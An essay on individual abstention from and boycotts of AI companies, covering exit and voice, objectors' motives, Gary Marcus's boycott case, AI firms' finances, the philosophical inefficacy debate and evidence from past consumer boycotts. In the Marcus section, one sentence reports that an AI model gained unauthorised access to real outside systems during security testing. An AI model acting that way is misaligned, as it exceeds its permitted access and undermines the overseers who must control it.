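# Personal boycotts of AI: refusing the work, the products and the candidates

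## What individuals can withhold from AI companies

People who object to how companies develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes withhold their labour, their business, or their votes and political donations. Companies cannot build AI without skilled staff, so refusing to work for them affects development directly. Customers bring in revenue, and even users who pay nothing add to the user numbers that attract investors. Votes and donations influence who writes the laws that govern the companies.

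One employee is a far larger share of an AI company's staff than one user is of its user base. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). ChatGPT, the chatbot of its rival OpenAI, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Anthropic acknowledged its dependence on staff when it filed to sell shares to the public, warning investors that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, might leave if they came to feel that the company was failing its own values.

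People can object to the money a candidate accepts as well as to the candidate. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI* describes local campaigns, under the name Purge Palantir, that press members of Congress to return donations from Palantir, a data-analysis company with military and policing clients. AI investors and executives also fund Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. A voter can refuse to support candidates who benefit from its spending.

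Abstention is one person's refusal to buy a product, work for a company or vote for a candidate, whether or not anyone else joins. The programmer Andy Balaam, for example, avoids large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and gives four ethical reasons in *Why I Don’t Use AI* (Balaam, 2025). A boycott, by contrast, is an organised refusal to deal with a company or product, meant to change the company's conduct. In a strike, employees stop work together but keep their jobs, and go back when they have a settlement. Hollywood's screenwriters struck in 2023, with the studios' use of AI among the main points of dispute, and won a contract that limits it. Public protest need not withhold anything, since a person who marches outside OpenAI's offices can still use ChatGPT.

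In everyday speech, people also use "boycott" to mean abstention. In Persuasion's *My Intelligence Isn't Artificial, Thanks*, Sam Kahn, an editor at the magazine, uses the word for a private decision to have nothing to do with AI. "Abstention" is the better word because Kahn asks nothing of any company. Kahn also admits to exceptions, such as Google Translate, and to occasionally downloading an AI app in a weak moment.

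### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to improve it from within, which he called voice. A subscriber who cancels and an engineer who resigns choose exit, while an engineer who stays and argues against a military contract chooses voice.

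Nobody needs permission to quit a product or a job, but a company that loses customers learns only that something is wrong, not what it is. Waging Nonviolence, which writes for protest movements, cites OpenAI's closure of its video generator Sora as one sign that public ridicule of AI is working, and says Sora closed because people were not using it. But usage figures don't distinguish people who refused Sora on principle from people who got bored with it. In an organised boycott, people try to solve this problem by announcing why they are leaving and what would bring them back. Resignations can work in the same way, as when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 and warned publicly that AI might kill everyone.

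Hirschman also worried that exit weakens voice. In his book's example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality notice the decline first and move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have told it what was going wrong. The same could happen at an AI company if its most worried employees are the first to resign. But in East Germany in 1989, the mass departure of citizens drove many of those who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change, and Hirschman later accepted that exit and voice had worked together there.

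Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, affects whether people leave or complain. Customers attached to a brand tend to complain before they leave. Employees are in a harder position, because managers have power over them and may treat a complaint as disloyalty, so a loyal worker may well keep quiet.

### Why people refuse

People refuse AI for reasons that have little in common, and a company could meet their demands one at a time. Some people fear that developers will lose control of advanced AI, and want development to stop or slow until somebody can show that the systems are safe. This objection applies to every frontier AI company, meaning those that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

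Objections to military and surveillance uses are usually narrower. Workers at Google and Amazon run No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against their employers' contracts with the Israeli military. No Azure for Apartheid, a parallel campaign aimed at Microsoft's cloud service, forced the company to void one such contract, according to Waging Nonviolence. A company can meet such a demand without changing the AI it builds. This is also true of many objections to AI companies' ties to governments, which may concern a donation or a friendship with someone in office. Anger at OpenAI's political ties helped start QuitGPT, the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT.

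People who expect AI to take their jobs, or to let employers watch them more closely, tend to want contract terms, and unions are the natural bodies to negotiate them. The screenwriters wanted a say in how the studios used AI but did not ask them to give it up. Other objections concern the labour used to make AI products. Balaam cites workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for classifying text, some of it traumatic to read, so that models would give acceptable answers. Better pay and conditions would answer part of that complaint.

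Artists, writers and programmers object that AI companies trained their models on creative work without consent. Balaam argues that commercial websites let search engines index their pages in return for visitors, and that a chatbot breaks this bargain by answering the question itself. Free software developers let anyone reuse their code on condition that the user credits the author and, under some licences, releases any derived work on the same terms. Balaam holds that AI models break those terms when they reproduce such code without attribution. Permission, credit or payment would satisfy these objectors, and none of these requires weaker AI.

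The environmental case against AI concerns the electricity and water used by data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run the models. Some opponents want cleaner power, while others want no data centre in their town. Waging Nonviolence counts at least 142 groups in 24 US states organising against data centres. Balaam doubts that companies will restrain themselves, because their leaders believe that more computing reliably yields better models. If Balaam is right, the environmental objection is harder to satisfy than it first appears, and is close to the demand for a slowdown.

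A few refusers have objections that no company concession could meet. Kahn worries that people who hand their essays, diaries and private questions to a machine lose personal agency by giving up something they ought to do for themselves. An essay in the online magazine UnHerd calls for a collective boycott on similar grounds, citing fears of dependence on technology companies and a decline in ordinary competence. A safer model or a greener data centre would not resolve these objections, and a more capable model might strengthen them.

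Many people hold several of these views at once, so coalitions form easily but are hard to satisfy. A company that ran on renewable power and paid every artist would answer two groups of critics, but not those who fear losing control of the technology.

### Gary Marcus's call for a boycott

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, made the clearest call for a boycott on grounds of AI risk in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published on September 9, 2026 (Marcus, 2026). The boycott would cover generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request. He accuses the leading companies of knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent, and of already causing harm. He also argues that neither they nor the US government has a serious plan to limit the risks.

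Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own employees. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had just written that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than people to act as people intend. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been similarly frank a few days earlier. Marcus acknowledges that some of this talk may be marketing.

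Marcus does not share Hubinger's fear of extinction. Marcus thinks humans are too widely spread, too genetically varied and too resilient to be wiped out, and would fight back against machines that tried to take over. Marcus worries instead about catastrophes short of extinction, such as pathogens designed with AI, wars started or escalated by AI-made disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," Marcus writes, where p(doom) is the field's slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. The essay therefore uses Hubinger's admission that there is no plan without adopting the forecast of extinction. That is a fair use of the evidence, because the lack of a plan also matters for lesser catastrophes.

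Marcus's diagnosis is also unusual among people who warn about AI. Marcus argues that present systems are too unreliable to trust, and that companies are giving them power over the world anyway. Marcus contrasts them with older, deterministic AI, such as the software that plans a driving route, which has never unexpectedly hacked a website. Nolan reports that Anthropic has since disclosed in its share filing that its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing, which gives Marcus some support. The emphasis on determinism is less convincing. An operator can set a language model to give the same answer to the same question every time, and the answer may still be wrong. Marcus seems to want predictable good behaviour, which determinism alone does not ensure.

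Marcus therefore wants companies to pause building, or at least deploying, what the essay calls "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values, and to stop giving such systems access to the internet. Marcus does not favour a permanent ban, even on superintelligence: "If the frontier labs get their house in order, we can lift the ban." Unlike Kahn's abstention, this boycott has a condition for ending, but the condition is vague enough that a company and a boycotter could easily disagree about whether it had been met.

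Marcus's own commitment to a boycott wavers a little, and the essay treats it as a second-best substitute for regulation. Marcus opens by declaring that the time for a public boycott has come, but later, after describing a loss of faith in Washington, only leans towards one as a last resort in case the government fails to act. Marcus expects the objection that China would carry on regardless, and replies that the United States should make a deal with China, which no consumer can do.

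Six weeks later, Marcus extended the list of grievances in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026) to include fake pornography, phishing, surveillance, the taking of artists' and writers' work, and a wave of hacking that October. Marcus noted that the effects on employment had so far been milder than some people expected.

### Where the money comes from

How much a chatbot company loses when a customer leaves depends on how the company makes money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, usage-based access for developers, and advertising. Subscribers pay a regular fee for more than the free version offers. Businesses buy access for their staff. Developers build the model into their own software through an API, a connection between programs. Advertisers help pay for the people who use ChatGPT free.

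Most people use ChatGPT for free. When OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in committed funding in March, it reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every 18 users. By the end of August, ChatGPT had just over a billion weekly users and advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about a dollar a year per user, so OpenAI loses very little money when a free user leaves.

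But free users are valuable in another way. In the same announcement, OpenAI put its user numbers at the centre of its case to investors and said ChatGPT's popularity at home helps it spread to offices, because "familiarity in daily life drives adoption at work." OpenAI was raising money and may have exaggerated, but the announcement still shows what it thinks investors want to hear.

Anthropic depends much less on the public. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) points out that its biggest customers are companies. The top five supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its revenue comes through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces. A person who never pays for Claude may still use it at work on an employer's account, and may have more influence by arguing over what the employer buys. Balaam's essay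 ends by asking fellow professionals to make their organisations more sceptical of AI.

Sales cover only part of what these companies spend. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, and investors' money covers the difference. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover about eleven quarters of losses at that rate. Anthropic's sales covered nearly all of its spending in the same quarter, when it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of nearly $17 billion. It also had $131 billion in cash in October, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and raised another $81.3 billion a month later by selling shares to the public, as CBS News' *Anthropic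 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported.

With reserves of that size, either company could lose some customers and keep training models. The loss would do more damage by lowering what investors expect the company to earn later, and so how much more they will invest. Investors have already had some warning of public feeling. In August, Gizmodo, citing CNBC, wrote that Anthropic's prospectus would list public hostility to AI as a key risk.

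## Whether one person's abstention makes a difference

The usual objection to giving up ChatGPT is that OpenAI will not notice. More than a billion people use the chatbot every week, and the company has no reason to change its plans when one of them stops. Ciriello argues in *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing* that campaigns such as QuitGPT mistake individual boycotts for meaningful resistance to a system dominated by a few entrenched technology companies. If so, an abstainer gives up something useful for no benefit.

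Philosophers have discussed the same problem in voting, pollution and especially meat-eating. Much of the best work on small acts in large markets is about buying chicken, where a person who stops is one customer among hundreds of millions.

### The threshold argument

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers a shopper who thinks a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than anyone gains from eating it. In a simple version of the case, the butcher gets chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases then have no effect on how many chickens farms raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who does not know how many others have bought chicken that day has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 birds. The expected effect, which is the chance multiplied by the size of the change, is one chicken.

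The size of the crate doesn't change the expected effect. With crates of 100, the chance falls to 1 in 100 but the order rises to 100, so the expected effect is still one bird. The threshold argument is that a small act has a small chance of triggering a large change, so its expected effect is not negligible.

Kagan then corrects a detail. If 67 people buy chickens on a given day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if only 66 had come. Even the fiftieth customer made no difference, because the next one would have triggered the order instead. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and for a shopper who knows nothing about the total, the chance of that is also 1 in 25.

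Kagan's argument depends on shoppers not knowing how many other people will buy a chicken. Kagan imagines a pro-chicken lobby group that phones a shopper and reliably reports that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. The shopper can then buy the 67th without affecting any chicken, and Kagan accepts that nobody who judges acts purely by their results could object. But shoppers don't get such calls, and Kagan thinks they ordinarily know little enough for the argument to work.

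### Budolfson's reply and the answers to it

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks ordinary people know more than Kagan allows. In one example, a man named Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest in a stove. If sales ever passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so on Kagan's reasoning each purchase should add about one shirt on average. But sales have stayed far below 18,000 for years, so the chance that one more purchase crosses the threshold is much smaller than 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect is close to zero.

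Budolfson argues that real supply chains resemble Richard's basement. Supermarkets throw meat away or sell it for dog food, wholesalers do the same, and this slack can absorb a small change in sales before it reaches any farmer. The slack need not be large, as long as it is reliably there at every stage. Budolfson also uses the example of electricity. A person who turns off the lights at home changes the load on the grid too little for any power station to detect, so the expected effect on power generation is nearly zero, even though a whole city doing the same would have a large effect.

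In *Against Inefficacy Objections*, McMullen and Halteman (2018) reply that a shopper learns very little from the existence of slack. Some slack gets used up before anyone reorders. If an egg producer refills a warehouse only once it is nearly empty, for example, the warehouse works like a bigger crate. Other waste stays the same whether sales are high or low, so it does not absorb any drop in sales. The shopper does not find out how close the next threshold is in either case. Richard's customer could see that sales were nowhere near 18,000, but few shoppers know even their own supermarket's ordering policy.

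They also explain how a small fall in demand affects farms. Most farmers accept a lower price and carry on, but competition leaves some barely in business, and these are the ones who lose a contract or sell their land over six months to a year.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, start with large purchases, for which there is evidence. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is below a million because extra demand raises the price, which leads some people to buy less. The effect of a million purchases is the sum of the effects of each purchase in turn, so the average effect is about 0.76 of a chicken. If one shopper's purchase had almost no expected effect, some of the others would need to have much more than the average effect, and a shopper normally has no reason to think that their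 own purchase has less effect than the others.

A defender of Budolfson could say that production changes only at a few distant thresholds. Isaacs and colleagues answer that nobody knows how close total sales are to a threshold. Americans eat about 9.6 billion chickens a year, and Isaacs and colleagues suppose that a shopper is 95% sure of the total to within 20 million birds either way. Using that assumption and the estimate of 760,000, they calculate that one purchase has an expected effect of at least 0.68 of a chicken, however unevenly production responds.

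They make a similar argument about lost signals. If nine out of ten changes in sales were lost between shop and farm, a single purchase would lose nine-tenths of its expected effect, but so would a million purchases. Since a million purchases do change production, most of the effect must be reaching farms.

They nevertheless agree with Budolfson about the T-shirts, and they agree that Kagan cannot derive an expected effect of one unit from the existence of a threshold by arithmetic alone. The argument also needs evidence that large changes in buying change production. Norcross, who also defends the threshold argument, concedes less and holds that the attacks on it fail.

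*When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 philosophy blog post, asks how many people would have to change their habits to get through Budolfson's buffers. If too few people are likely to abstain, the group has no more reason to bother than the individual does, but if enough are likely to, each member also has some chance of making a difference. A person therefore can't easily hold that a boycott would work but that joining it is pointless.

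### One ChatGPT subscription

A $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription comes to $240 a year. Dina reports that OpenAI ended September 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which is what it would take in over a year if it kept earning at the same rate. One subscription is about one part in 208 million of that.

A mass departure would be easier to see. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers supply about half its revenue, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, 2026). If ten million of those users each stopped paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $2.4 billion a year, just under 5% of its revenue.

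As a rough equivalent of Kagan's crates, suppose OpenAI bought computing power in $1 billion blocks, and bought one block fewer for every $1 billion of annual revenue it lost. About 4.2 million cancelled subscriptions would remove a block. Each cancellation would have a 1 in 4.2 million chance of triggering that cut, so its expected effect would be $240 less spent on computing power.

OpenAI's recent results suggest that its spending follows its revenue much less closely. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reported that OpenAI's revenue grew by $1 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026 while its operating loss grew by $3 billion. Its spending must therefore have grown by about $4 billion. In the next quarter revenue grew by $3.3 billion, more than three times as much, but spending again grew by about $4 billion, according to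 Dina's figures, which use a slightly different measure of the loss. Two quarters are thin evidence, but OpenAI seems to have been following a spending plan that did not depend on the latest sales.

At Anthropic, revenue and spending move more closely together. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion between the second and third quarters, while operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Spending rises with revenue partly because a company with more customers needs more computers to serve them. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice and at a high price. If losing customers let it buy less of that computing power, the savings would offset some of the lost fees without reducing spending on new models.

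Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company that loses some subscribers can't easily back out of a data centre contract, so in the short run these commitments weaken the link between sales and spending. Over a longer period they may strengthen it, because customers and investors will have to supply most of the money. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which would cover about a sixth of the total.

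A contributor to the online discussion *How should one feel morally about using chatbots* argues that a $20 subscription makes no difference to OpenAI's funding because the company can raise money from investors. If it needed another billion dollars, it would sell that much in shares. The subscription would slightly raise the share price, so the existing owners would give up a little less of the company, but OpenAI would raise the same amount.

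That effect on the share price is surprisingly large. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That was about 25 times its annualised revenue. If investors kept to that multiple, losing one subscriber would take $6,000 off the company's value. For now the owners would bear that loss, and training of new models would continue as before. But the contributor's argument holds only while investors are eager to buy, which they are because they expect revenue to keep growing.

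Nobody outside these companies knows how much less they would spend on new models if customers left in large numbers. The reasoning of Isaacs and colleagues still applies to AI, but one person's expected effect is only a share of whatever effect a mass departure would have. If losing ten million subscribers would make OpenAI spend $1 billion a year less on new models, one cancellation has an expected effect of about $100 a year. If losing them would not change OpenAI's spending, the expected effect is zero.

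People who think AI could kill everyone can calculate a large expected benefit from even a small cut in AI spending. OpenAI was spending at a rate of about $84 billion a year in the third quarter. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of this spending adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that kills eight billion people. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, or about one for every $1,000 spent. An abstainer who reduced the spending by $100 a year would then prevent one expected death about every ten years. This estimate depends on every dollar being equally dangerous and on no rival doing the work instead. If the added risk were a thousand times smaller, preventing one expected death would take about ten thousand years.

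One person's abstention may also influence other people, though not if the person cancels without telling anyone. Kagan leaves such effects out of the chicken example but says they are often significant and may be decisive. McMullen and Halteman argue that people who buy plant-based food make it easier for others to do so. *Why not just boycott LLMs?*, a post written for people worried about AI risk, suggests that technically minded early users might have an outsized effect because they are the customers AI companies most want. It also cites the bad press that artists created by filling the portfolio site ArtStation with images protesting AI-generated art.

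### Reasons that do not depend on the effect

Many abstainers would not change their minds if somebody proved that their choice had no effect. Some do not want to be complicit, or take part in a wrong, even if it would happen without them. Budolfson gives the example of a person who joins a group assault and violates the victim's rights even if the victim is no worse off for one more attacker.

Budolfson doubts that buying a chicken is much like this. The slack that keeps a purchase from affecting the number of chickens also keeps it from affecting the farm's income, so the shopper does not really support the farm. Budolfson's *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* extends the challenge to moral theories based on duties and rights, and argues that existing versions cannot explain what individuals must do in such markets. The objection is weaker for ChatGPT because subscribers pay OpenAI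 directly, and the company receives the money whether or not it changes its plans.

That account of complicity covers subscribers better than free users, who pay OpenAI nothing and cost it money to serve. Other accounts are broader. Isaacs and colleagues cite Tristram McPherson's view that buying animal products is wrong because the buyer cooperates with the wrongful part of the industry's plans. McMullen and Halteman describe another account, in which a buyer is complicit because they belong to a group of consumers whose purchases signal demand. A free user could belong to such a group, since OpenAI uses its total number of users to attract investors.

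On these wider accounts, it is hard to say where complicity ends. The philosopher Ted Warfield points out that a vegan who pays a phone bill helps to pay the wages of people who eat chicken. McMullen and Halteman calculated that $100 spent on a phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs, which is small enough to ignore. Avoiding close ties to AI is harder, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build it or sell it alongside things that people need for work. An abstainer who objects to complicity has to accept that it comes in degrees and decide how much is too much. The objection also assumes that the company is doing something wrong, so it gives people who think OpenAI is behaving acceptably no reason to abstain.

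People in online discussions have compared using a chatbot to eating at a restaurant whose owner killed a family. One objected that AI companies are reckless, not malicious, and another replied that most people would avoid a reckless killer's restaurant too. The comparison shows that people sometimes refuse to deal with someone without expecting the refusal to achieve anything. But the owner has already killed people, while the worst harms that critics of AI fear have not happened.

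Integrity is a more personal reason to abstain. A person who campaigns against a technology and relies on it every day may feel divided. Isaacs and colleagues mention Moti Gorin's argument that people who condemn factory farming should go vegan to avoid harming themselves. Bernard Williams made the classic case for integrity with the example of a chemist who is offered work on weapons. Whether the argument applies to chatbots depends on what a person believes. Sam Kahn thinks that people lose something by handing their thinking to a machine, so he would act against that belief by using a chatbot. Someone who only thinks that companies are developing AI too fast might use one and campaign for regulation without inconsistency.

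Integrity is also no reason to abstain for anyone who does not share the belief, and it can turn into a concern for one's own moral purity that harms other people. A doctor who refused to use an AI system that caught fatal errors would put a patient at risk for the sake of a principle. The objection has little force against someone who stops using ChatGPT to plan holidays, because that harms no one else.

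Fairness matters once other people have begun to abstain. If a boycott made AI companies more careful, everyone would benefit, including people who kept their subscriptions. Someone who wants the boycott to succeed but leaves the sacrifice to others is free-riding. Kagan mentions the related idea that a group can have a duty none of its members has alone, but finds it unclear how such a duty passes to each member.

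The fairness argument applies only if a boycott exists and has some prospect of success. It does not bind someone abstaining alone, who has nobody to be fair to, or someone who never wanted the boycott. A supporter who needs ChatGPT for work may be able to do a fair share by organising or giving money instead.

### The case against abstaining

Abstaining can cost a person much more than it costs OpenAI. If ChatGPT makes someone who earns $60,000 a year 1% more productive, and the worker gets the benefit, abstaining costs them $600 a year and denies OpenAI $240 in subscription fees. People who work on AI safety would lose even more, because they have to use the models to find out how the models misbehave, and they may get more done with an AI assistant that writes their code.

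An abstainer can lose less by making exceptions. A safety researcher can test ChatGPT at work and avoid it at home, and OpenAI loses almost as much as it would from a full boycott. Other people won't miss it, because productivity gains vary widely between jobs and may go to the employer anyway. But it is easy to keep adding exceptions, and a boycott in which everybody exempts the uses that matter most to them would not cost a company much.

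Donating money may achieve more than withholding it from OpenAI. A sum of $240 is about one part in 350 million of OpenAI's spending in a year, but one part in 10,000 of the budget of a small AI safety charity with $2.4 million. If the danger from AI is enormous, both donating and abstaining become more valuable, so the size of the danger is not a reason to prefer abstaining. A donor can also choose the most useful work available, while an abstainer has to hope that OpenAI cuts something dangerous.

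An abstainer can also donate the $240 saved by cancelling, which makes the comparison closer than it looks. If the worker for whom ChatGPT is worth $600 keeps the subscription and donates everything they gain after paying OpenAI, the charity gets $360. If they cancel and donate what they save, the charity gets $240 and OpenAI gets nothing. The choice is between $120 more for the charity and $240 less for OpenAI. The extra $120 probably does more good if the charity is well run, because OpenAI's spending follows its revenue only loosely. But this holds only if the subscriber actually donates the money, and it would not satisfy someone who objects to complicity, because a donation does not undo the payment to OpenAI.

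The last objection is that other countries will build advanced AI anyway, and people who raise it usually mean China. Chinese companies already make capable models, and a boycott by American consumers would not stop them. Objectors fear that a boycott would slow American companies and leave the lead to a government they trust less.

A critic who says one person's abstention is too small to make AI safer can't also argue that it will help China win. The argument about China applies to a boycott large enough to slow American companies, or to regulation that would do the same. And it doesn't address many of people's reasons for refusing. For example, an illustrator whose work an American company copied has the same claim to payment whatever Chinese companies do.

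The objection is serious for people who fear losing control of AI, because a disaster that began in China would reach everyone else. The deal with China that Marcus proposes makes some sense, because both governments have reason to fear an AI that nobody can control, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it. A large boycott could at most show politicians that voters want such a deal.

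The journalist Derek Thompson asks how sure anyone is that China would go ahead, which people often state as a fact. Chinese companies have learned a great deal from American ones and might slow down if they had less to copy, or they might see an American pause as their chance to take the lead. Since nobody can rule out either, the objection should count for less than if China's course were certain. A Chinese engineer can likewise justify working on dangerous AI by saying that the Americans will build it anyway. If enough people in both countries reason like this, both predictions will come true.

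## Choosing a target and a demand

Anyone boycotting AI has to decide what to give up and what would end the boycott. They could refuse all generative AI, the products of every frontier AI company, or those of a single company such as OpenAI. The choice depends on what they object to, and it affects how many people will join and whether anyone can grant their demand.

### All AI, the frontier companies or one company

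Refusing all generative AI makes most sense for people who object to the technology itself. Sam Kahn's worry about handing one's thinking to a machine applies to a small free model as much as to ChatGPT. Gary Marcus's boycott is also this broad. A big advantage of refusing everything is that a person who gives up every chatbot sends no money to a rival company. But a total boycott is hard because search engines, phones and office software now come with generative AI built in, so people often use it without choosing to. No single company can satisfy a boycott of the whole industry, so its supporters have to make their demands of governments or hope that the companies act together.

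A boycott of the frontier companies suits people who fear losing control of AI, since that danger comes mainly from the most capable systems. They can still use a transcription program or a small model that runs on a laptop. But they have to decide how many of a company's products to boycott. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so a strict boycotter would give up Gmail and YouTube, while a more relaxed one would give up only the Gemini chatbot.

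Broad boycotts tend to end up with exceptions. Resist and Unsubscribe, a 2026 campaign against companies that its organisers think have too much influence over the US economy and president, asks people to cancel services from nine firms, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers ask supporters to delete Facebook and WhatsApp but not Instagram, which they need to spread the message. They recommend QuitGPT to anyone who would rather do only one thing.

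A boycott of a single company is much easier to explain and join. The company's managers can also end it by changing their conduct, which gives them a reason to negotiate. The drawback is that most people who leave will probably go to a competitor.

### What earlier boycotts achieved

Most boycotts do little damage to sales, but some still win concessions. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts of US companies that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 firms in the sample, 53 conceded to the boycotters, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Firms were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. An earlier fall in sales made no statistically significant difference.

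King, a management professor at Northwestern University, concludes that managers fear for their company's reputation more than its sales. People who join a boycott may never have been customers, like the animal rights activists who boycott the fried chicken chain KFC, an example he gives in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. Someone who has never paid for ChatGPT could still help a campaign by getting it into the news.

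The 37% success rate is probably too high for boycotts in general, because King's sample leaves out those that newspapers ignored. Reporters may also be more interested in boycotts that already look likely to win, so some coverage may result from a campaign's strength rather than cause its success.

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined 133 boycotts from the same years and compared each target's share price over two days with the price expected from its past performance and the wider market. Shares fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each later day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Demonstrations, celebrity supporters and formal organisations brought a boycott more coverage but had no effect on the initial fall. Large companies were more vulnerable, while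 companies with spare resources, such as plenty of cash or little debt, were less so.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both very large and well funded, so these findings have opposite implications for them. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*), and 0.7% of that is about $10 billion. But none of King's boycotts received more than six further articles in the newspapers he searched, whereas journalists write about Anthropic constantly, so one more critical story is unlikely to move its shares by 0.7%.

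King also found that companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired firms drew 4.4 times as much boycott coverage as companies not on the list, and he thinks they do best to concede early. Similarly, Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, so it may have more to lose from a campaign about safety than a rival of whom people expect less. But if campaigners always go after the company most likely to listen, the others learn that they can avoid being targeted by not listening. OpenAI may also be sensitive to a boycott. The AI researcher Frank van Harmelen argues in VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) that it cares about its image as much as the oil company Shell or the airline KLM does.

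Shopping records show more directly what customers do. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a Latin American food brand, praised President Trump, and many Latino leaders called for a boycott. Trump's supporters answered with a buycott, in which people buy from a company to support it. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2022), Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu tracked the purchases of 33,486 households that had bought Goya products. Goya's sales rose by 22%, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but the increase disappeared within three weeks.

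News coverage had suggested the opposite, with more than 1,500 stories naming Goya in the headline and only 18 of them mentioning the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023). Latino customers, whom the boycott's leaders most wanted to reach, bought as much as before. Only 7% of American households bought Goya regularly and so could boycott it, while any shopper could join the buycott. Wang, Dube and Lee studied a much larger sample and found that supporters and opponents often cancel each other out in this way when companies make news on social issues, according to the Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*.

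Spotify is a closer parallel to ChatGPT than canned beans are. In January 2022 the singer Neil Young removed his songs from Spotify in protest at COVID-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast, and many people called for a boycott. *Spilling More Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) used card payments from a panel of 1.56 million Americans to track Spotify's paying subscribers. After adjusting for the existing trend and the time of year, it found no drop in any of the following eight weeks. The online discussion faded within two weeks. The data did not cover free listeners, who could have left more easily.

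Liaukonytė and colleagues suggest that personal playlists and automatic renewal kept subscribers from cancelling. ChatGPT subscriptions also renew automatically, and a long-standing user may have years of saved conversations there. But many people already use more than one chatbot and can ask another the same question without losing anything.

Bud Light shows that a boycott can cause a lasting loss. In April 2023 the beer brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservative drinkers stopped buying it. Liaukonytė and her co-authors estimated that its sales fell by about 28%, according to the brewing magazine Brauwelt. Bud Light had been the best-selling beer in the United States, but by July 2024 it had 6.5% of beer sales in shops, behind Modelo with 9.7% and Michelob Ultra with 7.3% (Fortune, 2024).

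Bud Light drinkers could easily find another light beer that tasted much the same. Liaukonytė told WUSF (2023) that she had expected this to matter, because the Goya boycott had worked better on products with close substitutes, such as beans, than on its adobo seasoning. Once sales fell, shops gave Bud Light less shelf space, which reduced sales further. The company also failed to attract a buycott. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) connects this with the chief executive's statement, which Brauwelt describes as an ambiguous apology. People also order beer in front of their friends, but few others know which chatbot they use.

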